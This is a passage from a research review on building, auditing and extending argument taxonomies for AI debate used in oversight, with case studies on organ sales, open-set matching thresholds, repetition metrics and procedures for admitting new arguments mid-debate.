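*TaxoBench* (2026) found similar gaps in taxonomies that models had written to organise research papers. Of the 1,000 taxonomies it examined, 77.5% lacked core branches that experts recognised, and 83.4% were structurally unbalanced, for example with too much detail in one area and too little in another.

A longer list is not necessarily more complete. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) tested two methods of using models to classify software problems. For one subject, the human-written taxonomy had 92 entries, while the first method produced 307 on average and the second produced 83. But on another subject, the second method created two nearly identical categories for the same kind of network failure, and annotators split between them. Asking a model to remove the duplicates may not be enough, since *PERSPECTRA* (2026) reports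 that models tend to overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints in a set of arguments.

A taxonomy of arguments written by several current models would probably include nearly every point that at least two people in a small panel would raise. It would therefore be a good first draft, perhaps better than one a single designer could write. But it would probably also contain duplicates and broad compromises, and leave out narrow proposals and arguments that depend on a particular case. Those omissions would be hard to notice because other models would tend to make them too.

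### Could categories widen free argument?

A list can also serve as a set of prompts, with the model free to go beyond it. Hayati, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test of this in *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?*. They asked models for many opinions on a statement, each with a few words naming the values behind it, such as teamwork or creativity. They compared the results with those from the same prompt without the request for these words, and measured variety as the average distance in meaning between the reasons the models gave.

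On claims from an online debate forum, having the model name values raised GPT-3's variety score from 0.153 to 0.205, but GPT-4's only from 0.370 to 0.378. When GPT-4 had no worked example to follow, naming values lowered its score from 0.267 to 0.241. The benefit may therefore be small for current models. Because the models chose the values themselves, the method couldn't direct them to a category they would never have considered.

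Hayati and colleagues also kept asking GPT-4 for more opinions, up to 20 per statement. On the forum claims, it produced about eight distinct groups of values for each side, while crowd workers produced about eleven. Asking repeatedly is therefore unlikely to fill all the gaps.

Categories from outside the model might help more. Designers could take them from argument schemes, specialist literature or people affected by the motion, and send a separate request for each so that the model can't skip the difficult ones. They should also send some requests with no category, in case the list steers the model away from some arguments. To test this, researchers could give a model the New York Times questions and compare equal numbers of essays written with and without categories. The main measure would be how many of the arguments made by only one person each method recovered.

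For the organ motion, asking a model for an argument about the poor might produce only the general charge of exploitation. Asking it what a debt counsellor would worry about seems more likely to produce the pressure argument, but the designers would first have to think of a debt counsellor.

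## How can a system notice an argument its taxonomy lacks?

The pressure argument may come up in a debate even though nothing on the list suggests it, because a language model sometimes goes beyond the category it was given and people in recorded debates aren't limited to the list. Software can then compare the argument with every entry on the list and report that none fits.

### From a speech to a list of candidates

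Suppose a speaker in the organ debate says that surgery always carries some danger, but that the bigger worry is that lenders will expect people in debt to sell a kidney once it is legal.

The system starts by splitting the speech into argument units, each with one claim and the speaker's reason for it. This speech contains two, about the danger of surgery and the pressure on debtors. In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, Lai (2026) had people check units that a language model had extracted from AI debates. The model had captured every major argument in 98.8% of the English speeches and 95.9% of the Chinese ones, but it left the reason blank in about 32% of all the English units. Without its reason, the pressure argument might be recorded only as "a legal market would harm the poor".

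A matching model then scores each unit against each entry. The scores in this table are invented. The last column shows the pressure argument with its reason removed.

| Theme | Surgery is dangerous | Lenders would press debtors to sell | A market would harm the poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual freedom | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Saving lives | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Black market | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
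| Medical risk | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Altruism | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

Next, the system applies a threshold *t*. If *s*(*a*, *k*) is the score of argument *a* against entry *k*, the rule is

assign *a* to the entry with the highest *s*(*a*, *k*) if that score is above *t*; otherwise reject *a*.

With a threshold of 0.7, the system puts the point about surgery under Medical risk and correctly rejects the full pressure argument. Without a threshold, it would force the pressure argument into Individual freedom. A threshold doesn't prevent every forced fit, because the shortened version of the pressure argument passes it and goes under Medical risk.

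The system then groups similar rejected arguments from many debates. If other speakers said that relatives would pressure the poorest member of a family, their arguments would be grouped with this one, and the group would suggest that the taxonomy lacks an entry. An argument that came up only once won't form a group but may still be decisive, so reviewers should see the ungrouped arguments too.

Finally, a person or a second model compares the rejects with the list and decides whether an existing entry covers them. This check matters because many rejects do fit the list, as Shi and Cocarascu found when they re-examined unmatched arguments. *Co-DETECT* (2025) describes software that combines several of these steps. A language model labels texts using a draft codebook (a set of written rules for applying labels), flags texts that the codebook describes poorly, and groups them for an expert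 to review.

### What a threshold costs and saves

IBM researchers Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues measured the trade-off in *Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond* (2020), before large language models were in common use. Their software chose key points from a collection of comments and matched every comment to its best key point. Crowd workers then judged a sample of 500 matches from each of three collections. The matching model, RoBERTa, dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so the exact figures are outdated.

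Precision is the share of matches that are correct. The last column is calculated from the two before it. For arguments, it is (0.752 − 0.6 × 0.906) ÷ 0.4.

| Collection | Precision with 60% matched | Precision with all matched | Rejects whose best match was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments, 5 key points | 0.906 | 0.752 | about 52% |
| City survey, 20 key points | 0.763 | 0.514 | about 14% |
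| Product reviews, 2 key points | 0.731 | 0.568 | about 32% |

Matching every argument to a key point produces 248 wrong matches per 1,000 arguments. Rejecting the 400 with the lowest scores avoids 192 of these but discards 208 correct matches. Rejecting 200 avoids 131 wrong matches and discards 69 correct ones. A stricter threshold finds more of the badly matched arguments, but a larger share of the arguments reviewers have to read are false alarms. Some of the wrongly matched arguments belong under a different key point on the list, so fewer than 192 of the 400 rejected arguments would make a point the list lacks.

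Even among the highest-scoring fifth of arguments, 9% of the matches were wrong. In the most common error, the software matched an argument to a key point that was close but had a different meaning. For example, it matched an argument that criminals deserve to be caught by any means, including entrapment, to the key point that entrapment is sometimes the only way to catch them. An unlisted argument is likely to resemble a listed one in this way, with the same subject and side but a different reason.

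A threshold that works on one collection may fail on another. Bar-Haim and colleagues used a threshold of 0.856 for arguments and the survey, but raised it to 0.999 for product reviews because the lower threshold put around 90% of the comments on most topics under a single key point.

### Can newer models recognise that nothing fits?

The general task is called open-set text classification. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026) defines it as assigning a text to a known class or rejecting it as unknown. Many text systems are still closed-set, which means they have to choose a known class every time.

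Language models can behave like closed-set systems even when no rule forces them to. *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) reports that when the correct answer was removed from the options, models still tried to pick one of the others. Those models are old now, but Tai and Li found a similar problem in *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), where they had Llama 3.3 sort reports of political violence in Pakistan into eleven specific types and "other". Of the reports that belonged in "other", the model put only 42% there and labeled 30% as assassinations.

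Part of the problem was that the written rules defined "other" mainly by what it was not. They also required labellers to use "assassination" when someone finds a body with bullet wounds, even without any sign that the killer had singled out the victim. Tai and Li revised the rules to require such a sign and to state when "other" applies. On new reports, the model's F1 score for "other", which combines precision with the share of true cases found, rose from 0.429 to 0.535. This suggests that both a residual category and the categories easily confused with it need careful definitions.

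Many language-model matchers give no score that a designer could apply a threshold to. Those tested in *Topic Matching in the Wild* (2026) answer yes or no for each pair, and the few unreadable answers count as "no match". In a detector for missing arguments, these failures would look like arguments the taxonomy lacks. The share of yes answers from several models, or from repeated runs of one model, would give a rough score.

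Researchers have rarely tested open-set methods on arguments. In *How to Handle Different Types of Out-of-Distribution Scenarios in Computational Argumentation?*, Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2023) tested models on eleven tasks in which the topic, the kind of text or the language was unfamiliar, but none of the tasks required the models to recognise a new category of argument.

Such a test would be easy to create. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) describes how researchers turn ordinary topic datasets into open-set tests by treating only some of the topics as known. For organ sales, researchers could delete Altruism from the five themes and count how often the system recognizes that the argument that payment crowds out free donation fits none of the remaining four. The results would probably be too optimistic, because designers choose themes that are easy to tell apart,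 whereas an argument they overlooked may resemble several themes.

Rejecting an argument is also easier than working out what new category it belongs to. In one prompt, *MOSLD-Bench* (2026) gives a model some texts and the known classes, and asks it to find and name the new classes. This wording implies that new classes exist, so a model might invent some.

### Measuring repetition in AI debates

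Lai tested several of the necessary tools on AI debates, although the main aim was to find out whether later speeches add anything new. Models debated each of 71 World Universities Debating Championship motions in English, Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese, for a total of 426 debates. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 filled the four speaking roles, and each model kept the same role in all six languages for a given motion. Each side gave an opening, a rebuttal, a cross-examination and a closing, making eight turns of four or five sentences each. Extraction produced 13,118 arguments, about 31 per debate.

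An embedding model turned each argument's claim into a vector, a list of numbers that places claims with similar meanings close together. If *z*(*a*) is the vector for argument *a*, scaled to length 1, the similarity of two arguments is the product *z*(*a*) · *z*(*b*), which is 1 for identical vectors. The prior-argument similarity of *a* is its similarity to the closest earlier argument:

*r*(*a*) = max *z*(*a*) · *z*(*b*), over all arguments *b* from earlier turns.

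The score for a turn is the average of *r*(*a*) over its arguments. In one debate, the claim that art can be "assessed" objectively and the claim that it can be "evaluated" objectively had a similarity of 0.997.

Chinese debates scored about 0.05 higher than English ones with all three embedding models Lai tried. Debates in each of the other four languages scored higher than English ones with some models and lower with others. When Lai machine-translated a sample of the debates into English, most of the Chinese gap disappeared with the main embedding model, so much of the gap probably comes from how that model represents Chinese text.

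In a second set of 426 debates, each speaker had to introduce at least one argument, example, causal mechanism, effect on some group or trade-off that had not come up before. This lowered the average similarity only slightly, by 0.015 to 0.025 with the main embedding model (in English, from about 0.66 to 0.64). But a separate judge model rated the development of the arguments about 0.9 points higher out of 10 in both English and Chinese. The speeches also got about a quarter longer, which may explain some of the improvement.

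The extraction model also labelled each argument with a type from a list Lai wrote by hand: causal, moral, institutional, practical, stakeholder, historical, economic, legal and safety, plus "other" and "unclear". The model had to choose the single best fit, even if several types applied. For 2.1% to 3.9% of arguments, depending on the language, it gave a label outside the list, such as "philosophical" or a compound of "historical" and "economic". Lai moved all of these to "other". An argument that fits two types can therefore end up in the same category as one that fits none. This didn't affect the similarity scores, but it would confuse a designer using "other" to look for gaps in the list.

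The similarity scores agreed only weakly with human judgement. Annotators compared 200 arguments with their closest earlier arguments and judged how far each one repeated them. The rank correlation between their labels and the similarity scores was 0.195, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Given one repeated and one unrepeated argument, the repeated one had the higher score 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

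High similarity often meant that a speaker was answering an earlier point. In a sample from the most similar tenth of pairs, a language model classified 35% as rebuttals, 36.5% as refinements and 28.5% as redundant restatements. In another test, a language model judged the 200 pairs directly. It ordered them much better than the similarity score did, with a correlation of 0.553, but it would have raised 167 false alarms as a detector of new arguments, because it called 167 of the pairs new when the annotators had called none of them new.

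### Comparing arguments with the list

The same formula can compare an argument with a taxonomy. The entries on the list, *T*, take the place of the earlier arguments:

*c*(*a*) = max *z*(*a*) · *z*(*k*), over all entries *k* in *T*.

A low score means the argument is far from everything on the list. Lai's results suggest that this test would often fail for single arguments, especially rebuttals. If the list included the claim that a ban harms poor people who would choose to sell, the pressure argument would use most of the same words as that claim and might get a high score. The system would then treat the best reply to a listed claim as the claim itself, and such replies are among the omissions most likely to change a verdict.

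The score would be more useful for raising an alarm when the average over many arguments falls, because random errors partly cancel out in an average. The 59% figure means the two groups' averages are about a third of a standard deviation apart, if both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. If a comparison with the taxonomy separates listed from unlisted arguments just as poorly, and the share of unlisted arguments rises from 10% to 40%, the average score would fall by 0.3 × 0.33, or about 0.1 standard deviations.

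The average for one debate of 31 arguments has a typical random error of 1/√31, or 0.18 standard deviations, which is large enough to hide the fall. Over 50 debates, the error shrinks to about 0.025, and the fall would be obvious. Arguments within a debate are related, so a real system would need more than 50 debates.

A designer could therefore track the average and investigate when it falls, with a separate baseline for each language and embedding model. A fall would show that the list suits recent debates less well than earlier ones, but not which arguments are missing. A single missing argument would hardly change the average, even if it were decisive.

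### Residual labels and disagreement

A simpler way to notice a missing argument is to count how often labellers choose "other", but the count can be misleading. Tai and Li's scores for the original rules imply that their model used "other" about 8% more often than it should have, so the overall share was nearly right. Yet about 61% of the reports it labelled "other" belonged in another category, and it missed most of the reports that should have had that label.

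With a second codebook, for statements about European summits, the model placed 70 statements in the catch-all category, but 29 of them belonged in a specific category. The share of statements in the catch-all category can also be low because another category is very broad, as with the thirteen schemes that Henselmans and colleagues used. A sudden rise in this share is probably more informative than its level, as long as the labelling rules and the model have stayed the same.

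An "other" label is more useful when it comes with an explanation. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), model judges sort the ways AI systems fail to verify their own scientific code. A judge that chooses "other" has to explain what the existing categories don't capture, and the researchers review these cases alongside the original records. In the organ debate, an explanation such as "this is about pressure from lenders" would help a reviewer identify an argument the taxonomy may lack.

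Disagreement between labellers can reveal arguments that they forced into ill-fitting categories instead of marking as "other". Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 language models and three people answer yes-or-no questions about texts from 14 political science studies. They measured disagreement among the models as 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share answering yes. This is 0 if all the models agree, 0.26 if two of the 13 dissent, and 0.5 if they split evenly. In the seven studies where people agreed most, the models' disagreement averaged 0.075 on texts where all three people gave the same answer and 0.250 on texts where they didn't.

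Nakamura and colleagues recommend sending texts that models label differently to human reviewers. If labellers split the pressure argument between Medical risk and Individual freedom, a reviewer would probably notice that it belonged under neither. But many disagreements have causes other than a missing category. In one of the 14 studies, clearer rules alone raised agreement among the three people from about 0.27 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement.

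Models can also force an argument into the same ill-fitting category. When Tai and Li repeated their test with a second model, Gemma 4, it had the most trouble distinguishing "other" from assassination, as Llama had. Disagreement between models is a good way to choose which arguments to review first, but a label they agree on may still be wrong.

### An unrestricted debater run in parallel

All these signals have a serious weakness if the list controls what the debaters can say, because nearly every argument in the transcript will then match an entry. The better the restriction works, the less likely the signals are to appear, however many good arguments the list leaves out.

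A system can run a second debate on the same motion without the taxonomy. It then extracts the arguments from both debates and reports those that appear only in the unrestricted one and match no entry in the taxonomy. Researchers can add each of these arguments to the restricted debate and rejudge it to see whether that argument changes the verdict.

A separate debate may take a different course, though, and never reach the claim that needed an answer. It may work better to show the unrestricted debater the restricted transcript at each turn and ask how it would reply. For example, after Alice argues that a ban harms poor people who would choose to sell, the restricted debater might answer with medical risk while the unrestricted one raises pressure from lenders. This roughly doubles the text the models have to write, but designers could do it for only a sample of debates.

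The instructions could also steer the unrestricted debater away from familiar arguments. In a small test on ten motions, Lai told speakers to review the whole debate silently and restate nothing, which lowered similarity by 0.029 in English, compared with 0.022 for the milder instruction in the full set of debates. A designer could go further and give the debater the taxonomy, then ask for the best argument that no entry covers. Some of these arguments would be new but weak, so the judge should hear the opponent's answer before deciding whether they matter.

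The unrestricted debater shouldn't be a model that was trained on debates using the list, since that training might lead it to keep to the listed arguments. Using several different models would help somewhat, but the models in *Argument Collapse* tended to miss the same arguments. If the unrestricted debater finds nothing new, that is only modest evidence that the list is complete.

### Asking what is missing

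After a restricted debate, the system could ask the losing debater what it would have said if the list had allowed it, which takes little extra work. Unlike the winner, the loser has a reason to point out a missing argument that could have changed the result, particularly if a good answer can reopen the verdict. The loser should have to state the argument in full, because otherwise a dishonest debater could blame the list for every defeat.

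In a debate on organ sales, a judge may also notice that nobody has discussed what would happen to people who can't pay their debts. But judges in AI oversight usually know less than the debaters, so they will tend to notice only gaps in subjects they already understand. A specialist or someone the policy affects may do better. For example, a debt counsellor or a transplant nurse could read the transcript and say what they expected to find in it. Their answers can go through the same matching steps as any speech.

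### Arguments that nobody makes

None of these methods can detect an argument that nobody makes. A threshold can reject an argument, and labellers can disagree about one, only after someone has made it. The unrestricted debater and the debt counsellor can supply new arguments, but only ones that occur to them. If no one thinks of pressure from lenders, there will be no unit to extract, and every score will be the same as if the argument didn't exist. The estimates based on rare arguments can suggest how many more arguments a group of speakers would eventually make, but not what those arguments are.

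To learn how far to trust the system when it flags nothing, designers could insert known unlisted arguments, such as Rippon's, into old transcripts and count how many it flags. This would test the matching steps but not whether a debater would have raised the arguments. To test that, designers could choose motions on which the specialist literature contains a strong argument that the list lacks, and check how often the unrestricted debater finds it without help. The model's training data may include that literature, so arguments published after its training ended would make a fairer test.

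## How can the taxonomy be extended during or after a debate?

Once someone notices that a taxonomy lacks the pressure argument, its designers have to decide whether to add an entry, how broad to make it and which replies to store with it. This is easier after a debate, when they can compare arguments from many debates and nobody is waiting for a verdict. Most of the research is about extending a taxonomy at that stage, but it comes from work on persuasion, public consultation, law and the organisation of research papers. None of it tested whether a judge reaches better verdicts with the longer list.

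### Asking people for arguments and replies

The simplest way to extend a list of arguments is to ask people what they would argue. Chalaguine, Hamilton and colleagues (2018), in *Argument Harvesting Using Chatbots*, did this with a chatbot that asked women why they didn't exercise more. The chatbot had almost no information about exercise. It asked each participant for a reason, and asked her to expand on it if her answer had fewer than 12 words. Then it asked what she would advise a friend with the same problem, which produced a counterargument. Next it asked why she didn't follow her own advice, which produced a second reason, and asked for advice about that one too.

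In two rounds with 170 participants, the researchers collected 284 pairs of reasons and counterarguments. Women from the same groups then checked the 120 reasons from the second round. For 78% of these reasons, at least seven of ten women thought the reason was complete enough to give advice on. The question about following one's own advice is especially useful because it draws out an answer to a reply. Designers who add only an objection and its first reply may leave out the argument that decides the exchange.

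The method was worse at turning rare reasons into entries. Software grouped reasons that had the same underlying value, such as family or comfort, and shared more than half their words, but it grouped only 131 of the 284 reasons. Some of the rest used unusual synonyms, and others were specific reasons that nobody else gave. Before this step, Chalaguine and colleagues had already deleted 18 chats because each included a value that participants had chosen fewer than five times in all.

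For a later study, *Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot*, Chalaguine, Hamilton and colleagues (2019) asked 40 people why they ate meat. The researchers grouped 81 of the 111 reasons under six headings, including taste, nutrition and convenience, and discarded the other 30. Two of the discarded reasons were that the person had eaten meat since childhood, an argument none of the six headings covers. The software didn't group these two because their wording was too different.

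The researchers then asked both meat eaters and vegetarians to counter each of the six popular reasons, and had people vote for the replies that made their point best. Meat eaters' replies received slightly more votes on average, but the top reply to every reason came from a vegetarian. Designers should therefore collect replies from both sides.

Chalaguine and Hunter (2020), in *A Persuasive Chatbot using a Crowd-Sourced Argument Graph and Concerns*, used a much larger collection of 1,288 crowd-sourced arguments about university fees in the UK. They linked the arguments in a graph of attacks five levels deep, with about three counterarguments to each argument. A chatbot searched for the stored argument closest to the user's message and replied with a counterargument to it. If it found no match, it used one of seven general arguments for keeping the fees.

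In an average chat, only five of the chatbot's 12 arguments came from the graph, and the other seven were defaults. Only seven defaults existed, so the chatbot must have used all of them in nearly every chat, unless it repeated itself. Of the 100 users, 23 said it had addressed all their points. A list of more than a thousand arguments can therefore still leave a system without a specific reply most of the time. These figures don't measure how many arguments the graph lacked, because the software may have missed some matches, and one version of the chatbot also used a default when no counterargument addressed the user's main concern. Chalaguine and Hunter had also limited the graph to arguments containing at least one of a set of common topic words, such as "loan" or "tax", which would exclude an unusual argument that used none of them.

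### Looking for comments unlike the others

All three studies favoured arguments that many people made. In *A Hybrid Intelligence Method for Argument Mining*, van der Meer, Liscio and colleagues (2024) describe HyEnA, a method that starts with a search for variety instead. They tested it on comments from 26,293 Dutch citizens about three ways to relax COVID-19 restrictions.

For each policy, five crowd workers read 51 comments each and wrote down every new argument they found. To choose each comment, software picked the five comments that differed most in meaning from everything the worker had already read or written, then showed the worker the clearest one.

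Other workers then judged which arguments were the same. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs for *n* arguments, so the 91 arguments about one policy made 4,095 pairs. The software arranged pairs in chains from least to most similar. If workers judged a pair to be different, the software marked every less similar pair in the chain as different too. If they judged the pair to be the same, it marked every more similar pair as the same. This reduced the number of comparisons from 4,095 to 1,538. Finally, ChatGPT wrote one sentence to represent each group of arguments.

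Van der Meer and colleagues compared HyEnA with the automatic key-point software that Bar-Haim and colleagues introduced in 2020. Coverage here means the share of comments matched to an argument.

| | HyEnA | Automatic method |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the varied comments that both processed | 34% | 16% |
| Precision | 80%, or 77% with ChatGPT's summaries | 56% |
| Key arguments per policy | About 17 | About 30 |

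HyEnA also scored higher on diversity, the number of key arguments with correct matches divided by the number of comments that both methods had seen, for all three policies. HyEnA's coverage looks low partly because about half the comments contained no clear argument. When each method's coverage was calculated over all the comments it had processed, the automatic method did better on one policy, a proposal to exempt immune people. Most people opposed that policy and many repeated the same objections, so a few popular key points covered many comments.

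A current language model would probably beat software from 2020 easily, so that comparison doesn't show that people are still necessary. The comparison with experts is more informative. Six experts had read roughly 3,000 of the comments and listed 30 arguments across the three policies. HyEnA's workers read 765 comments and found 25 of those 30, plus ten that the experts had missed, including one about young people's physical health.

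Two lists like these also provide a rough estimate of how many arguments are missing from both. If they were independent samples, the experts' 25 out of HyEnA's 35 would suggest that the experts found about 71% of all the arguments. Since the experts found 30, the total would be

30 × 35 ÷ 25 = 42,

and the combined list has 40. The true number is probably higher, because an argument that is easy for one group to find is usually easy for the other. Both groups also worked from the same collection of comments. But a designer could use this check to decide whether another round of collecting is worthwhile.

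The hardest step was deciding which arguments were the same. The workers' agreement on this was only 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. ChatGPT's summaries also tended to be more general than the arguments people had written, so a specific new argument can turn into a vague entry.

### Can language models discover legal factors?

Legal argument systems have a similar problem. A legal factor is a recurring pattern of facts that strengthens or weakens one side's case, and the systems build arguments by comparing the factors in a new case with those in old ones. CATO, an early system for trade secret disputes, lists 26 factors, such as the defendant bribing one of the plaintiff's employees. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) detected all 26 from the internal activity of three small language models reading short passages. However, a simple program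 that counted words and word pairs did almost equally well on those passages, and recognising a listed factor is easier than finding an unlisted one.

Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, asked GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 to suggest factors without giving them a list to start from. The models received a definition of a factor, one example from trade-secret law, and the judges' reasoning from 50 cases, ten cases at a time. The cases concerned whether American police had reasonable suspicion to detain a driver for drug trafficking. A person with no background in drug cases then tidied up the models' suggestions by following written guidelines. In a separate test, the models did the tidying themselves.

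Other models labeled which factors from the lists were present in each case, and the lists were scored on how well those labels predicted the court's decision. The score is a correlation, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than chance.

| Who wrote the final list | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| Experts | 0.32 to 0.61 |
| Models, with a person tidying up | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Models alone | At most 0.36 |

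The ranges cover two labelling models and two statistical methods. A person's help seems to matter, but the test set had only about 35 cases, and in one of the four comparisons the models' own list did slightly better than the person's.

The most interesting result for taxonomies is one new factor that Llama suggested, "Use of Disguise or Deception", based on a case in which a driver had two boxes wrapped in Christmas paper. Gray and colleagues had not noticed the passage about the boxes, and their expert list had nothing so specific. They thought disguise or deception could be a new factor or a subtype of "Suspicious Luggage", depending on whether other judges had used the same reasoning.

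The models also suggested factors that the law doesn't recognise, and the person tidying the list failed to remove all of them. For example, judges often mention an officer's training and experience, but this affects how credible the officer is, not how suspicious the driver was. How often judges mention a factor is therefore a poor test of its relevance. Someone who understands the subject should check new entries in a debate taxonomy, even those a model found.

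### Taxonomies that grow with their documents

Several systems update taxonomies of research papers automatically. *TaxoAdapt* (2025) starts with a taxonomy written by a language model and expands it to fit a collection of papers, mainly where a heading has many papers or some papers fit no heading. *AgenticScholar* (2026) creates a new entry when a concept matches no existing entry, and adds a sibling category when a distinct group forms within an existing category. In its examples, it adds "Range Search" as a new entry and later separates "Batch KNN" from neighbouring search methods.

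*Enriching Taxonomies Using Large Language Models* (2026) filters proposed entries for relevance and redundancy. It also records whether each entry was in the original taxonomy or added later, which would help anyone auditing a debate.

When new material arrives, designers can rebuild the whole taxonomy or update only part of it. *Taxonomy Maintenance In The Wild Over Evolving Scholarly Data* (2026) compares the two approaches on quality, running time and cost. In one form of partial updating, the software makes a small taxonomy from the new papers alone, matches its concepts to the existing ones and merges the two taxonomies. For a debate taxonomy, partial updating lets most labels keep their meaning, but poor categories from the first version may remain for a long time.

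It is unclear how well these methods would work for arguments. Papers on the same subject often belong under their own heading, but arguments on the same subject may need different replies. Expanding the taxonomy based on the number of documents would also tend to miss an argument that appears only once.

### Systems that accept new arguments during a debate

Some systems let people add arguments during a debate. Krauthoff, Meter and Mauve, in *Dialog-Based Online Argumentation*, tested one called D-BAS at the University of Düsseldorf in 2017, where students discussed how to improve an overcrowded computer science course. Participants see one argument at a time and respond to it. They can then choose an existing statement as a reason or write a new one, and D-BAS displays similar statements as they type to discourage duplicates. The discussion grew from ten statements to 265 in less than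 three weeks.

The students also moderated the discussion themselves. They flagged 47 statements, including five as duplicates, and other students voted on the proposed changes. All five were duplicates, and the researchers found no others. Students raised two flags too late to get enough votes for a decision before the discussion closed. Most decisions were unanimous, but the students had little reason to abuse the system, unlike debaters in a zero-sum game.

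D-BAS limits participants to five kinds of reaction to an argument. They can reject the premise, accept the argument, deny that the conclusion follows, point to a stronger argument on the other side, or say they don't care. Krauthoff, Meter and colleagues, in *D-BAS*, checked these options by asking 36 people to answer an argument in their own words, and every answer fitted one of the five. But people picked the option that matched what they had written only 72% of the time at first, and 83% after the researchers shortened and colour-coded the options. Combining a short fixed list of reactions with an open collection of arguments seems sensible for other debate systems too.

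CHAL similarly keeps its 27 attack strategies fixed while agents add material to their positions. In one set of debates reported in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, the Supernaturalist agent began with two pieces of evidence and finished with an average of 8.7.

ArgChat, a chatbot that argues from a stored graph, makes new arguments from one user available to later users. It compares each user's message with the stored arguments on the topic. If one is similar enough, it can save the message as an alternative wording. Otherwise it creates a new argument, and a language model suggests which existing arguments it attacks or supports.

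According to the guide to ArgChat, the software sometimes merges different arguments or stores the same one twice. It can also have trouble answering a new argument, because it replies only with stored arguments already linked to the user's argument or its target. If none of them is suitable, it reports that it has no valid response. In a competitive debate, a judge should not count the lack of a response as a win for the new argument, which may be unanswered only because it is new.

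### A procedure for adding an argument mid-debate

None of these systems was designed for two opponents trying to win over a judge. The procedure proposed below combines parts of them and adapts them to the requirements of AI debate.

1. **Proposal.** A debater states the new argument in full, identifies the claim it answers, and explains why the closest entry on the list doesn't cover it.
2. **Review.** A reviewer who will not give the verdict checks whether the argument is relevant and new, but leaves its truth for the debate.
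3. **Provisional entry.** The argument enters under a temporary label that applies only to this debate.
4. **Reply.** The opponent answers in free text, without having to use the list, and the proposer may respond once.
5. **Record.** The transcript states which version of the list the debaters used and what they added to it.
6. **Decision.** After the debate, the designers make the entry permanent, merge it with another or remove it.

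In the organ debate, suppose Alice argues that a ban must harm poor people who would choose to sell. Bob proposes the pressure argument, names Individual freedom as the closest theme, and explains why its claims don't cover his argument. The reviewer admits it as P1. Alice replies with the point about a generous minimum price, and Bob answers with the point about desperate sellers. The record shows "version 1.0 plus P1", and P1 might become a permanent entry in version 1.1.

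The reviewer may know less than the debaters, which makes relevance hard to judge. However, the reviewer can ask whether the argument's premises would affect the verdict if they were true, which doesn't require knowing the subject. With an AI judge, the system can also run a separate copy of the judge with and without the new argument, without showing the result to the copy that gives the actual verdict. One such test is not enough to reject an argument, because the argument may matter only in combination with something that comes up later. The system should save all rejected proposals so that designers can check whether the reviewer is excluding good arguments.

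### How debaters could misuse additions

A losing debater might propose many new categories in the hope that one of them works or that the opponent runs out of time. A limit on proposals would prevent this, but giving both sides the same limit can be unfair if the list already covers one side's arguments better. In the earlier example, each side had five equally strong arguments but the list included only two of those against, which left the judge 89% sure. If each side may add two arguments, the side against can reach four, which lowers the judge's confidence to 67%, but a third addition is needed to lower it to the correct 50%. One solution is to count only rejected proposals towards the limit. This lets a side fill a real gap, but it makes the debate longer and gives the reviewer more influence over the result.

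A debater could also save a new argument for the last turn, when the opponent can't answer. Liu and colleagues prevented such surprises in their detective debates with a rule that rebuttals could develop interpretations of earlier evidence but not introduce new evidence. This rule is easy to enforce, but it can exclude a decisive fact. Under it, Bob could probably make the pressure argument late as a new interpretation of poor people's choices, but he couldn't introduce evidence that lenders had pressured people to sell.

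A guaranteed reply is a better remedy when accuracy matters more than length, but one reply may not be enough. If the debate stopped after Alice's point about a minimum price, she would win even though Bob has an answer. The procedure therefore lets the proposer respond once, and a judge who is still unsure could allow another exchange. Each late addition then requires at least two extra statements.

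Duplicates can distort the judge's view as well as waste time. In the earlier example, the pressure argument moved a judge from 60% to 33% in favour of legal sales by dividing the odds by three. If Bob enters it again as "exploitation by lenders" and the judge counts it as independent evidence, the odds fall by another factor of three and the judge ends up at 14%. Searching for similar entries before admission would catch many duplicates, but it requires comparing every proposal with the whole list, and a mistaken match would keep out a new argument. In doubtful cases, the reviewer should admit the argument during the debate, tell the judge that it overlaps with another, and leave merging until later.

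Finally, if each debate can change the list, results from different debates become hard to compare. A model might score better in June than in May because its arguments improved or because the list grew. The guide to ArgChat recommends that experiments use a fixed snapshot of the topic, along with fixed models and settings. Designers could issue new versions at set intervals and use each one to relabel the same sample of old debates. They would then know how much of a change in scores came from the list, but the relabelling would add work to every release. For debates that decide something important, designers should still allow provisional entries between versions, because including a decisive argument matters more than keeping scores easy to compare.

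### When to admit, split or merge a category

Gray and colleagues told the person who tidied up their factors to give each one a clear boundary, but not to turn every fact into its own factor. They also advised considering a factor that appeared only once, because the model had seen only a small sample of cases. The IBM team was stricter and required a theme to apply to at least three motions. That is reasonable for a list of stock arguments, but for oversight it would be better to admit an argument if it either recurs or changes a verdict in a test. An argument that matters for only one motion can have an entry attached to that motion.

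There is good reason to split a category when the arguments in it need different replies. CATO has separate factors for information that someone could learn by reverse-engineering a product and information that the defendant actually learned that way. A plaintiff might answer the second by disputing what the defendant did, but that wouldn't answer the first. In a debate on organ sales, "harm to sellers" could cover both surgical risk and pressure from lenders, but better hospitals would reduce only the surgical risk.

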